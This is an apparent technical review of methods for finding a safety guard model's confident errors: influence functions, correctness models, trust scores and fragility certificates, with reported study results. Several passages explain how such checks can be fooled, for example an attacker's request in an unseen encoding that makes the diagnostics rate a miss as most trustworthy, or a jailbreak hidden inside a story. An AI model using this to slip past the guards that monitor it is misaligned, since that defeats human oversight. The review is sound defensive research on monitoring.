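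Gradient products of two losses shrink even faster. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2023), in *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection*, derived the product for a network's last layer. It equals the similarity between the two texts' internal features, multiplied by a factor that depends on how well the model fits both labels. If the model gives each example's label probability $\alpha$, their formulas for two classes reduce to a factor of $2(1-\alpha)^2$ when the labels match and $-2(1-\alpha)^2$ when they differ. The factor's magnitude is 0.02 at $\alpha = 0.9$ and 0.0002 at $\alpha = 0.99$. Using $d$ for the test input removes one of the two shrinking terms, but the training example's term remains.

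### How many examples would have to go

Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, use influence functions to measure how fragile a decision is by looking for the smallest set of training examples whose removal before training would have flipped it. This set has 17 examples for "for my novel" and 1,601 for "in Python", although the guard is equally confident in both cases.

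The basic algorithm estimates how much each training example supports the predicted probability, sorts the examples by that support, and adds up the estimated effects of removing them until the predicted probability would cross the decision threshold. The improved algorithm takes the resulting set as a candidate, updates the parameters as if those examples had been removed, recalculates the influences, and looks for a smaller set inside the candidate. It repeats this until it can't find a smaller set, which takes 2.3 passes on average.

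Yang and colleagues tested both algorithms on five binary text classification tasks. The classifier was always logistic regression, applied either to word counts or to features from BERT, an encoder model. The table shows the improved algorithm's results with BERT features. The set size is an average over the decisions for which the algorithm found a set.

| Task | Training examples | Set found | Decision flipped after retraining | Average set size |
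|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 9,632 | 53% | 44% | 239 |
| Movie reviews | 6,920 | 79% | 72% | 303 |
| Tweet sentiment | 18,000 | 90% | 68% | 569 |
| Emotion (joy or sadness) | 9,025 | 83% | 71% | 327 |
| Essay grades | 11,678 | 9% | 8% | 135 |

On hate speech, the task closest to a guard model's, the sets averaged about 2.5% of the training data. Retraining confirmed the flip for 44 of every 53 decisions with a set, or about 83%. The basic algorithm's sets were more than twice as large, averaging 546 examples, and flipped slightly more decisions (49% of all test posts). The search for smaller sets therefore sometimes stops before it has found enough examples to flip the decision.

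Many sets were smaller than average, and for many decisions, removing a few tens of training examples was enough to change the result. Yang and colleagues plotted set size against confidence for movie reviews and essays and found many decisions with moderate or high confidence that removing relatively few examples would change. In one case, the classifier labelled a positive movie review negative, and removing a single training example would have reversed the label. That example was a negative review. Both reviews mentioned sex and drugs but had little else in common.

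A guard could accept a confident decision only if its removal set has at least $k$ members, with $k$ chosen on labelled validation data, and defer it otherwise. This evidence doesn't justify adopting that rule. Yang and colleagues show that set size differs from confidence, but they didn't test whether decisions with small sets are wrong more often. Their two worked examples are both errors, but they chose these examples to show how a person could contest a decision.

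When the algorithm finds no set, as for 47% of the hate-speech decisions, it is also unclear whether the decision is robust or the estimate has failed. For "for my novel", the estimated effects of all 18 safe examples add up to only 1.0, less than the 2.2 needed to bring $d$ to zero. Both algorithms would therefore find no set, even though removing 17 examples is enough. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) note in their survey, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, that related examples can have a joint effect much larger than the sum of their individual effects. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) adds terms for pairs of examples to correct such sums. A decision may also have several different removal sets, and a model trained with another random seed may have different ones.

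### How far the output would vary with other training data

Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Can You Trust This Prediction?*, audit a prediction by approximating how much it might have changed if the developer had drawn a different training sample from the same source. Influence functions make such an estimate possible without retraining. When someone resamples $n$ examples with replacement, each original example appears once on average, with a variance of about 1. Every missing or extra copy shifts $d$ by roughly that example's $\delta_i$, so the variance of $d$ is about

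$$s^2 \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i^2$$

For "for my novel", this gives 18 × 0.056² + 2 × 0.5², or about 0.56, and a standard deviation of 0.75. The range within two standard deviations of −2.2 corresponds to confidences from 0.67 to 0.98. For "in Python", the standard deviation is 0.075 and the confidences range from 0.89 to 0.91. An operator could accept a decision only if the low end of this range exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, the guard would act on "in Python" and defer "for my novel".

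Unlike the removal set, this diagnostic always returns a number, never needs to extrapolate to the removal of hundreds of examples, and fits the cost-based thresholds of Chow's rule, because the operator can apply them to the unfavourable end of the range. However, it requires the Hessian. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) point out in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* that alternatives designed for interpreting deep networks cannot imitate resampling in this way.

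The standard deviation measures only the variation due to which training examples happened to be sampled. If annotators followed a bad instruction and mistakenly labelled all 1,800 "in Python" prompts safe, any resample would contain nearly the same proportion of mislabelled prompts. The standard deviation would stay at 0.075, and the rule would accept all the resulting errors.

### Whether the influential examples agree

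Another approach is to read the labels of the most influential examples. In *INFFEED*, Banerjee, Sarkar and colleagues (2024) use these labels to revise doubtful ones in training data for subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech and sarcasm. They train a model on most of the training data and hold back the rest. For each held-back text, they find the most influential training examples and replace the text's label with the one chosen by a vote among those examples' labels. They then fine-tune the model on the revised texts. To save time, they search only among each text's nearest neighbours.

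A vote weighted by influence raised a BERT classifier's macro F1 (the average of the per-class F1 scores) from 0.622 to 0.653 on HateXplain, a collection of hateful, offensive and normal posts, and from 0.765 to 0.799 on another hate-speech dataset. With DistilBERT, a smaller model, the weighted vote raised the HateXplain score from 0.641 to 0.657, while a simple majority vote lowered it slightly to 0.639. Each test set had 500 texts.

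These gains suggest that the influential examples' labels carry some information about the right label. The corresponding rule for a guard would accept a confident decision when most of the influential examples have the same label as the decision, and defer it otherwise. Banerjee and colleagues changed labels before training and measured the final model's accuracy on every test text, so they did not test such a rule.

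The rule also depends on which training examples vote. Banerjee and colleagues look for helpful examples, meaning those that lower the loss on the text's current label, which in use would be the guard's own decision. For "for my novel", the examples that help the label "safe" are the 18 safe ones, so their vote would confirm the decision even if it were wrong. If the voters are instead the examples with the largest effects in either direction, the two unsafe examples come first, with effects of 0.5 each. A vote among the top three would then go against a decision that 90% of the relevant training data supports. A vote among all 20, weighted by effect, would be an exact tie, because the effects in the two directions cancel at the minimum of the training loss. An operator would have to use labelled data to choose the number of voters and the weighting, and compare the result with a plain vote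 among nearest neighbours.

*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) uses influence functions to estimate how much individual labellers or experts affect a model's predictions. The same method could show when a guard model's confident decision depends mainly on one annotator's judgement.

### Finding the wrong labels behind a decision

Influence functions have more direct support as a way to find mislabelled training data. A wrong label shifts the parameters so that the model fits similar, correctly labelled examples less well, so removing the mislabelled example should lower the loss on correctly labelled data.

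Jørgensen and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten fours and nines. They relabelled 20% of the nines as fours and trained a small network. They then scored each training image by its average influence on the loss of the test images that the network had misclassified. At one threshold, this flagged almost 90% of the relabelled images and 0.40% of the others. The training set had 11,791 images, about 1,190 of them relabelled, so roughly 96% of the flagged images had wrong labels. On chest X-rays, relabelled images also tended to have higher scores than the rest.

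Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test on text. They changed the labels of a random share of the examples, trained BERT on the result, and measured each example's influence on a small set of clean reference examples, 50 per class. Averaging over all the reference examples gave noisy scores. Influence between examples from different classes was small and about equally likely to be positive or negative, while influence within a class was almost always positive. They therefore averaged within each class and kept the lowest average. This found more of the wrong labels with less variation between runs, except when they measured influence by cosine similarity. Their theoretical explanation is weaker for a guard that chooses only between "safe" and "unsafe". In their formulas, the label factor for two examples of the same class equals the factor for different classes in size when there are two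 classes, and the ratio between them grows as the number of classes minus one.

Both experiments changed labels at random. Errors in a guard's training data are more likely to follow a pattern, for example because annotators overlook threats in slang. When most examples of a type have the same wrong label, the few correctly labeled ones conflict with the majority, and the method would flag those unless the reference examples include correctly labeled examples of that type.

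Repairing labels can take little human work. In another experiment, Banerjee and colleagues had a model label a large extension of the training data, then asked people to check only the examples with a negative influence on validation data, about 1 in 1,000. The resulting model performed almost as well as one trained entirely on human labels.

For individual decisions, a reviewer could use the removal set to find the few training examples on which a confident decision depends, and defer the decision if any of them appears mislabelled. But this requires a person to inspect the examples each time, and that person could often label the prompt itself in the same time. Influence functions are probably more useful offline, where an operator can trace confident errors found in audits to training examples, correct the labels and retrain the guard.

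### Accuracy in deep networks

No study appears to have used influence scores to choose which of a language-model guard's confident decisions to accept. The evidence for the four diagnostics comes from text classifiers, and the strongest results on removal sets come from logistic regression, which Yang and colleagues chose because the theory holds there. They left more complex models to later work.

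Basu and colleagues found influence estimates unstable in deep networks. According to Nguyen and colleagues' summary of the result, the estimates get worse as networks become more complex, partly because of the shape of the loss, the linear approximation and the shortcuts for computing with the Hessian. Errors in single scores can partly cancel when a study averages over many inputs, as in the search for wrong labels, but an accept-or-defer rule can't rely on this averaging because it has to work for one decision at a time.

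In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) asked LLMs to answer questions and then state a probability that the answer was right. For each case, they retrieved ten training texts that resembled the question and answer and ten that resembled the request for a confidence value, then compared the two groups' influence on the stated confidence. For OLMo2-13B, a model with public training data, the texts resembling the question and answer had the greater influence in only about 44% of comparisons, compared with about 59% for the smaller OLMo2-7B. The researchers use their main measure only to compare whole sets of questions, not to assess single answers, because they note that individual influence scores can be noisy and sometimes predict the effect of retraining poorly.

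Xia and colleagues conclude that LLMs may learn to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified. They also found that texts about the subject won a larger share of comparisons when they included only questions the model had answered correctly. This is the closest thing to evidence that the source of a model's confidence is related to whether the model is correct, but it is a difference between groups of answers to factual questions and doesn't show that influence scores could identify the wrong answers.

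The results also depend on which part of the network supplies the gradients. In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Vitel and Chhabra (2025) added wrong labels to eight language datasets, fine-tuned several models, removed the 30% of training examples with the worst influence scores, and retrained. On Mistral 7B, accuracy was 10% to 15% higher when the scores came from the best layers than when they came from the worst. The early and middle attention layers usually did best on the larger models, and the final classification layer usually did worst. On Llama 3.2 1B, no combination of layer and method beat removing examples at random.

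This complicates using only the last layer to save computation, as Koh and Liang did. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which last-layer gradients did as well as those from the whole network. In Vitel and Chhabra's results, the ranking of layers changed with the way scores were combined. When they replaced averaging with voting, in which each layer and validation example votes for the most suspect training examples, TracIn scores from Mistral's last layer rose from 12th place to joint first. Scores from early, middle and late layers correlated only weakly, so two operators who examined the same decision using different layers could get different lists of influential examples.

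Even a perfect estimate would describe only one training run. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that the random seed can significantly affect an example's influence.

### Simple baselines and cost

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) compare influence methods with simpler ones in *DATE-LM*, on a task close to the work of guard models. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones and fine-tuned LLMs on the mixture. They then used each method to rank the training data, with some other unsafe examples for reference, aiming to place the hidden unsafe examples first. A harder version included distractors in the harmless data, such as polite refusals of toxic requests. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, averaged over three datasets.

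| Method | Without distractors | With distractors |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| Similarity of internal features (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS, a gradient method for LLMs (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Cosine similarity of gradients (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| Gradient product (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.371 | 0.234 |
| EK-FAC, with an approximate Hessian (Llama 3.2 1B) | 0.609 | 0.334 |

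Comparing the texts' internal features, which needs no gradients, beat every gradient method in the table, with or without distractors. The formula for last-layer gradients suggests that the two approaches overlap because the gradient product is itself a feature similarity, multiplied by a factor that is tiny for well-learned examples.

The distractors hurt every method based on the fine-tuned LLMs but barely affected the guard models. Jiao and colleagues found that the influence methods wrongly flagged many safe refusals as unsafe because they were similar in style to the unsafe data. A guard model that classifies responses learns from pairs like these, in which the same harmful request is followed by a refusal labelled safe in one example and a harmful answer labelled unsafe in the other. Influence scores that fail to separate the two would give a misleading account of the evidence behind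 many of the guard's decisions.

The task was to find unsafe training data, so these scores do not show how well the methods would find a guard's mistakes. Influence was still useful here, since removing the 30 training examples that LESS ranked as most unsafe and then retraining made the models safer. Similarity is also not always better than influence. In Yang and colleagues' test on movie reviews, which again used logistic regression, removing the examples with the greatest estimated influence changed the classifier's predictions more than removing the most similar ones.

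The computation required is another obstacle. Jiao and colleagues could not run EK-FAC or DataInf, another method that approximates the Hessian, on an 8-billion-parameter model. When they selected fine-tuning data for a model of that size, comparing gradients took 11 times as much computation as random selection, and comparing internal features took 6 times as much. Xia and colleagues used about 642 hours on high-end graphics processors, even though they scored only a few retrieved texts per question instead of the whole training set. By contrast, Yang and colleagues' improved algorithm took about half a second per decision on an ordinary processor for hate speech classification with BERT features.

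That difference suggests a compromise. An operator could keep the guard's internal features fixed, fit a logistic regression on them to the guard's training labels, and compute removal sets or spreads for that small model. The estimates would be accurate for the small model and take little compute. However, they would be informative about the guard only where the two models agree, and they would miss how the training data shaped the guard's earlier layers.

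### Well-supported errors and unfamiliar inputs

A decision can have overwhelming support in the training data and still be wrong. Suppose the policy for "in Python" changes so that requests for a certain kind of script become unsafe. The 1,800 old examples are still labelled "safe", the removal set still has 1,601 members, the spread is still small and the most helpful examples still agree. None of these diagnostics detects the error, because they measure only how firmly the guard learned its answer from its data.

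Spurious correlations have the same effect. When a guard wrongly blocks a question about killing a computer process, thousands of training examples containing violent threats may support its decision. Influence functions can help expose this pattern once a person reads the examples and sees that they are irrelevant. *Influence Tuning* (Han and Tsvetkov, 2021) goes further and adjusts the influence of training examples on a text classifier's predictions, so that the classifier relies less on unwanted correlations. Both steps need someone to recognise the correlation. External correctness models, such as those in *CorrectGuard* (2026), instead use labelled errors to estimate whether a guard's decision is right.

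The diagnostics can be completely misleading for inputs far from the training data. Suppose an attacker writes a request in an encoding that never occurred in training, and the guard's initial random weights for those symbols happen to give $d = -4$, a confidence of 0.98 in "safe". No training example changed those weights, so every gradient product with this input is zero. The usual Hessian approximations add a small constant to keep the inverse finite, and the estimated influence is then also zero. The spread is zero and no removal set exists, so this decision ranks as the most trustworthy possible under two of the four rules.

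Real guards share parameters between inputs, so the estimates would rarely be exactly zero, but low influence would still be ambiguous. It can mean that a decision has so much support that no single example matters, or that it has no support. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* adopts the second interpretation. It measures whether any example in a trusted set can account for the model's behaviour on an input, and treats behaviour that none of them explains as suspicious. Because it uses a trusted set, it doesn't need the original training data, which many guard operators don't have. An operator who adopted the idea would have to distinguish the two meanings of a low score, for instance by first checking whether the trusted set contains any similar inputs, which is itself a test for distribution shift.

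## Can another model or signal find the guardrail's confident errors?

A correctness model learns from the guard's past decisions, each marked right or wrong, so unlike influence functions, it can in principle find errors that the guard's training data supports. Microsoft researchers have tested such models on guardrails. Other signals, such as an input's distance from known examples or the effect of deleting part of the input, take less compute and need no second language model. The evidence for these signals comes from images, tabular data and general-purpose LLMs used as moderators.

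### Learning from a guard's past mistakes

*CorrectGuard* is meant for operators who cannot check their guard's decisions by hand. Some AI platforms promise that no employee will read a customer's prompts, and many commercial guards return a label without a confidence. The operator then knows what the guard decided but not whether it was right. A correctness model can still run on this traffic. Given a text $x$ and the guard's label $\hat y$, it estimates the probability that the true label $y$ is the same:

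$$c(x,\hat y) = P(y = \hat y \mid x, \hat y)$$

It learns to do this from public datasets with known labels. The 13 datasets cover harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections, attempts to extract secrets, and harmless prompts. For each dataset, it was trained on the other 12 and then tested on the one left out.

This design comes from *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026). Fomin trained attack detectors on the internal activations of LLMs. For Llama 3.1 8B, the detector's AUROC was 0.996 when the test texts came from the same datasets as the training texts, and 0.912 when Fomin held out whole datasets. The detectors had partly learned to recognise the datasets. Six of the datasets contained only malicious text and five only benign text, so recognising one of these was enough to know the label. A correctness model could take the same shortcut by learning that a guard usually fails on texts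 formatted like a particular benchmark.

The three guards in CorrectGuard did badly on these datasets. On average they missed 46% to 59% of the harmful inputs and wrongly flagged 6% to 10% of the benign ones. The researchers trained separate correctness models for each guard, of three kinds:

- **Prompted.** GPT-5.4 received an instruction and ten examples of the guard's decisions, then judged whether a new decision was correct. Three versions differed in how they chose the examples and the instruction.
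- **Embedding-based.** A small neural network took the guard's label and an embedding of the text, which is a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning. A privacy-preserving version used a "fingerprint" instead: it removed personal details from the text, kept only the sign of each number in the embedding, and added random noise.
- **Fine-tuned.** Three open LLMs with 7 to 14 billion parameters learned to predict whether the decision was correct. Phi-4 was the best of them for every guard.

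The table shows how often each kind correctly judged whether the guard's decision was right, averaged over the held-out datasets. A program that called every decision right would have the same accuracy as the guard.

| Guard | Guard's own accuracy | GPT-5.4 (best version) | Phi-4 | Embedding | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
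| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

GPT-5.4 gained about 26 percentage points over that baseline for Granite Guardian, 11 for Qwen3Guard and 14 for GPT-OSS-Safeguard. The gains were uneven across datasets, and for Qwen3Guard the best prompted version beat the baseline on only 6 of the 13. It caught 61% of the guard's errors on average, and 57% of the decisions it flagged were wrong. All 13 datasets are public, so some may have been in GPT-5.4's training data.

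### Why the ranking can survive a new dataset

GPT-5.4 returned a verdict without a probability in these tests, so the results on calibration and abstention come from the fine-tuned and embedding-based models. None of these models was well calibrated on an unseen dataset. The lowest ECE was 0.206, for Phi-4 judging GPT-OSS-Safeguard, about twice the level that Liu and colleagues regard as poor. Phi-4's scores were still useful for telling right decisions from wrong ones, with an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.78 for the three guards.

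Bayes' rule explains how both can be true. For a decision with score $s$,

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid s)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid s)} = \frac{P(s\mid \text{right})}{P(s\mid \text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}$$

Suppose the guard was right on 60% of the training decisions but is right on only 30% in a new dataset. The last factor falls from 1.5 to 0.43. If the guard's errors still resemble its old errors, the middle factor stays the same, and the odds of every decision fall by the same factor of 3.5:

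| Score learned from the old datasets | Actual share correct in the new one |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.30 | 0.11 |

Every score is too high, but their order hasn't changed. The AUROC hasn't changed either, because it compares a random correct decision with a random wrong one, regardless of how common each is. Fixing the scores would require knowing the guard's accuracy on the new data, which an operator who cannot inspect the traffic doesn't know.

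The ranking also fails if the new data changes which kinds of text the guard gets wrong. Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned to judge Qwen3Guard, had an AUROC of only 0.554.

CorrectGuard used the scores for selective prediction, pooling all the held-out datasets. Accepting decisions in random order gave an AURC of 0.33 to 0.44, depending on the guard, and the best correctness model for each guard lowered it to between 0.17 and 0.22. A perfect ordering would have reached about 0.06 to 0.11. At a 15% error rate among accepted decisions, the best correctness models kept 37.5% to 52.0% of all decisions. At a 10% error rate, they kept 23.8% to 36.1%, while the fingerprint model kept 14.4% of GPT-OSS-Safeguard's decisions and less than 2% of the other two guards' decisions.

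These coverage figures were read from the test curves after the labels were known, so a threshold fixed beforehand could give a very different error rate. They also count misses and wrongful blocks together.

More importantly for confident errors, CorrectGuard compares its correctness models with random ordering, not with the guard's own confidence. The correctness models received only the label from each guard, because the researchers treated the guards as black boxes, even though all three are open models. CorrectGuard therefore doesn't show whether a correctness model beats a confidence threshold, or how many of the errors it finds had confidence above 0.9.

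Finding confident misses in ordinary traffic is also harder than finding errors in a benchmark where a third of decisions are wrong. In the earlier example of 10,000 prompts, the guard confidently passed 9,500 benign prompts and 15 harmful ones. Suppose a correctness model flags 70% of those misses and 10% of the correct passes. Reviewers would have to read about 960 prompts to find 10 or 11 harmful ones. If catching one miss is worth 100 reviews, this is barely worthwhile, and it is no longer worthwhile if the model flags more than about 11% of the correct passes.

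### A correctness model is also a guard

When there are only two labels, predicting whether the guard is right amounts to predicting the label. If GPT-5.4 judges a "safe" verdict to be wrong, it has classified the text as unsafe. The correctness probability converts directly:

$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid x,\hat y) = \begin{cases} c & \text{if the guard's label is "unsafe"} \\ 1-c & \text{if the guard's label is "safe"} \end{cases}$$

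If every guard decision that the correctness model judges wrong were reversed, the resulting guard's accuracy would equal the correctness accuracy, which is 0.84 for Granite Guardian. So part of the 26-point gain, perhaps most of it, may only reflect that GPT-5.4 is a better classifier than a guard with 2 billion parameters. CorrectGuard does not test this by having GPT-5.4 label the texts without seeing the guard's verdict. Its only baseline calls every decision correct.

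The published results suggest, indirectly, that these models mostly judge the text rather than the guard's verdict. A model that ignored the verdict would have the same accuracy whichever guard it judged. The embedding model's accuracy is nearly constant, at 0.73, 0.71 and 0.70 for guards whose own accuracies range from 0.58 to 0.69. The basic version of the GPT-5.4 prompt did best with the worst guard, Granite Guardian, at 0.84, compared with 0.76 for Qwen3Guard. If the verdict added much, a better guard should have led to a better final answer. I would not rely on this evidence too heavily, because the training examples also changed with the guard.

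Using the second model's score only to decide when to abstain also wastes information. Suppose the guard labels a prompt "safe" and the correctness score is 0.03. CorrectGuard's rule would withhold the decision, but if the score is reliable, the prompt is 97% likely to be unsafe and the system could block it without a review.

A separate evaluator still makes sense in some situations. GPT-5.4 may be too slow and expensive to screen every prompt before an answer, but it can judge a sample afterwards, while the embedding network is cheap enough to run on everything. A fingerprint model can help protect privacy because it never receives the text, although the fingerprints tested so far lose most of the useful signal. If a company has to keep a commercial guard that it cannot retrain and that returns only labels, it can use a correctness score to decide which decisions to review first. An evaluator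 also makes sense when a moderator chooses among many rules, because recognizing a wrong choice is a different task from finding the right one. In all of these cases, the operator should compare the guard alone, the evaluator alone and the two together before paying for both.

### Reading the moderator's own output

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, built a correctness model that never reads the content. It uses only what the moderating LLM returns, so it could not replace the moderator as a classifier. The LLM answers each moderation question with one digit: 0 for no, 1 for yes, 2 if there is too little evidence, and 3 if the policy doesn't settle the case. The correctness model then combines three groups of features:

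- Token probabilities, including the top answer's probability, its lead over the runner-up, and the entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the possible answers.
- The confidence that the LLM states, both as a number and as a band from "very low" to "very high".
- Whether the LLM answered 2 or 3. A 2 can go to a senior reviewer, while a 3 suggests that someone should clarify the policy.

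A ridge regression, a linear formula with a penalty on large weights, turns these features into a score, and a calibration step converts the score to a probability that the LLM is right. Bachar and colleagues also tried features from written reasoning but dropped them because reasoning inflated the LLMs' confidence and harmed calibration. Chegini and colleagues saw a similar effect in safety classifiers.

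Some of these features would be redundant for an ordinary guard with two normalised label probabilities. The top probability, the lead and the entropy would all depend only on the size of the logit difference, so they would rank decisions identically. New information would have to come from another source, such as the probability the guard puts on tokens other than its two labels, or an option to answer "unclear".

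Bachar and colleagues tested nine LLMs, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, the combined score had a higher AUROC for detecting errors than the best single probability feature for all seven LLMs with reported results. The gain ranged from 0.2 percentage points for GPT-4o to 9.9 for GPT-4o mini. On 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, the combined score did worse than the best single feature for six of the nine LLMs. The researchers fitted a new formula for each dataset, so these results don't show whether a formula fitted on one kind of content works on another.

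To choose the score below which a decision goes to a person, Bachar and colleagues minimise

$$C = c_{\text{mis}}\,U + (c_{\text{rev}} - c_{\text{mis}})\,K + c_{\text{rev}}\,F$$

where $U$ is the number of undetected errors, $K$ the number of errors caught, $F$ the number of correct decisions sent to review, and $c_{\text{mis}}$ and $c_{\text{rev}}$ are the costs of an error and a review. For GPT-4o mini on OpenAI's dataset, they report a cost of $38, compared with $132 for the best single feature and $127 for trusting every decision.

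Those savings look overstated. A caught error costs one review. The formula also subtracts the cost of the error that the review prevented, but that error is already absent from $U$, so the benefit counts twice in a comparison with always trusting the LLM. The published F1 scores and review counts make it possible to redo the sum. They imply that the combined score caught 105 of 150 errors and sent 43 correct decisions to review, while the best single feature caught 117 errors and sent 214 correct decisions. Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at about 0.64 of the cost of an error, which gives:

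| Method | Undetected errors | Reviews | Total cost (one error = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust every decision | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Best single feature | 33 | 331 | 245 |
| Combined score | 45 | 148 | 140 |

The combined score still costs 43% less than the single feature, but only 7% less than trusting everything.

The comparison also depends on the cost ratio, which reflects business lost to moderation mistakes and makes reviews relatively expensive. If an undetected error cost as much as 100 reviews, the single feature would be cheaper at these thresholds because it caught 12 more errors. But an operator with those costs would choose new thresholds for both methods, and the published figures don't show which would then be cheaper.

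Bachar and colleagues left out Llama Guard because its categories don't match those in their video dataset. They have therefore shown that their method is useful for some general-purpose LLMs, but not yet for guardrail models.

### Distance from known examples

Labelled examples can also provide a check without any second language model. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, proposed the trust score, which compares an input's distance to examples of each label:

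$$\text{trust score} = \frac{\text{distance to the nearest example of another label}}{\text{distance to the nearest example of the predicted label}}$$

Before measuring distances, the method can discard a chosen share of each label's examples from the sparsest regions, since these may be outliers. It can measure distances between raw inputs or between a network's internal features. Suppose a guard labels a prompt "safe", but the nearest safe example is 0.8 away and the nearest unsafe one is 0.4 away. The trust score is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, a warning that the prompt looks more like the unsafe examples.

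Jiang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the data and with enough examples, a high score means the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier, and a low score means it probably disagrees. A decision with a high score can still be wrong, because even the best possible classifier errs on ambiguous inputs.

In tests on tables with few features, the trust score found errors better than the model's own confidence did. The advantage shrank as the classifier became more accurate. On small images, the score gave little or no improvement, and on CIFAR-100 the result was essentially negative. The tests did not include guardrails. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) combines nearest neighbours with the classifier's output instead of using distance alone, but its worked example also uses a table, of credit card defaults.

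For a two-label guard, a trust score below 1 means that a nearest-neighbour classifier would have chosen the other label, so the score acts as a second guard that takes very little compute. It is poor at detecting unfamiliar inputs because it depends only on the ratio of the two distances. A prompt labelled safe that is 0.1 from the nearest safe example and 0.2 from the nearest unsafe one has a trust score of 2. A prompt in a strange encoding, also labelled safe, gets the same score at distances of 10 and 20, even though it resembles nothing in the data.

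Using the distance itself avoids that problem. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) tested whether the distance helps find the errors of a CIFAR-10 image classifier that was right 92.9% of the time. For each image, Gogulapati measured how far the classifier's internal features lay from the average features of correctly classified images with the same predicted label. A logistic regression then combined this distance with confidence and entropy. The last column counts the errors among the 5,000 images that each score ranked as most trustworthy.

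| Score | AUROC for errors | Errors in the top 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.923 | 8 |
| Distance | 0.822 | 48 |
| Confidence, entropy and distance | 0.881 | 34 |

Adding the distance made the ranking worse, especially among the confident decisions. When the threshold accepted 9,000 images, the difference was almost gone, with 286 errors accepted using the combined score and 283 using confidence alone. Gogulapati suggests that confident decisions have nearly identical confidence values, so a noisy distance can easily reorder them.

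The worse ranking also made certificates harder to obtain. With 250 labelled images and a target of at most 5% errors, confidence produced a certificate at 71% coverage, while the two scores that used distance produced none. With 1,000 images, coverage was 80.6% for the combined score and 84.8% for confidence.

ShiftGuard is a small study of one network, trained once, and despite its name includes no test on shifted data. The distance it uses is cruder than the trust score, so a better measure might do better. Still, adding a signal to confidence may not help. Distance may work even worse on text, where examples with opposite labels can lie close together, as refusals and unsafe texts did in Jiao and colleagues' tests.

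### Removing part of the evidence

A decision may be confident and yet depend on one small part of the input. Cenacchi, Cao and Yang (2026), in *Counterfactual Fragility Certificates*, look for such decisions by removing evidence and watching how the classifier's output changes. They worked with tables, where a group of features might be everything derived from one field, such as a person's income. The method has four steps:

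1. Replace each group in turn with a neutral value taken from the training data, and record how far the margin falls. The margin is the predicted label's lead over its nearest rival.
2. Remove the groups one after another, starting with those that caused the largest falls, and count how many removals it takes to change the label.
3. Average the share of the margin lost along the way. If a margin of 4 falls to 2 and then to 1, the average is (0 + 0.5 + 0.75) / 3, or 42%.
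4. Weaken groups partially, and record the mildest weakening that changes the label.

A fixed formula combines the number of removals, the average loss and the mildest weakening into one fragility score. Here, "certificate" means a record that anyone can recompute, with no statistical guarantee.

Cenacchi and colleagues tested whether the fragility score detects brittle decisions, defined as those with confidence of at least 0.9 that lose half their margin or change label under random masking and noise. Across seven datasets, its average AUROC was 0.915, compared with 0.510 for the best score based on output probabilities. Reviewing the 20% of cases with the highest fragility scores caught 88.9% of the brittle decisions, compared with 31.8% to 37.4% for confidence-type scores. In a test based on fields that were actually missing or unknown in the data, the AUROC fell to about 0.82.

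But a brittle decision can still be correct, and the study doesn't measure how well the score finds errors. This distinction is especially important for a guard. Suppose a long, otherwise harmless document contains one sentence of attack instructions, and the guard correctly labels it "unsafe". Deleting that sentence correctly changes the label to "safe", so the decision counts as brittle because the guard found the evidence. Deleting text can change which label is correct, which a paraphrase isn't supposed to do.

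Confident misses cause the opposite problem. If the guard has missed a harmful sentence, deleting that sentence leaves a harmless text, which the guard will still label "safe". Most other deletions won't change the label either, so the miss looks stable. An exception would be a jailbreak that hides a request inside a story, where deleting the story could expose the request and change the label to "unsafe". That would be a good reason to hold the prompt for review. Cenacchi and colleagues tested only tables, so it is not yet known how often this would happen with real jailbreaks, or how many harmless stories an operator would have to review to catch them.

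## What if people disagree about the label, or errors fall on some groups?

Every error rate so far counts a decision as wrong when it differs from a label that people chose, but people often disagree about the label. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), Bisharat, Skees and colleagues studied 9,553 Instagram comments that most annotators considered cyberbullying. All five annotators agreed on the severity (mild, moderate or severe) of only 4.1% of them. People also disagree about whether content is "safe" or "unsafe", though that choice is easier than grading severity. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people rated 225 prompts on a four-point harm scale. Of 945 pairs of ratings, both people chose "completely harmful" in 23.9% and "completely safe" in 15.6%. In the other pairs, they disagreed or both chose the same middle rating.

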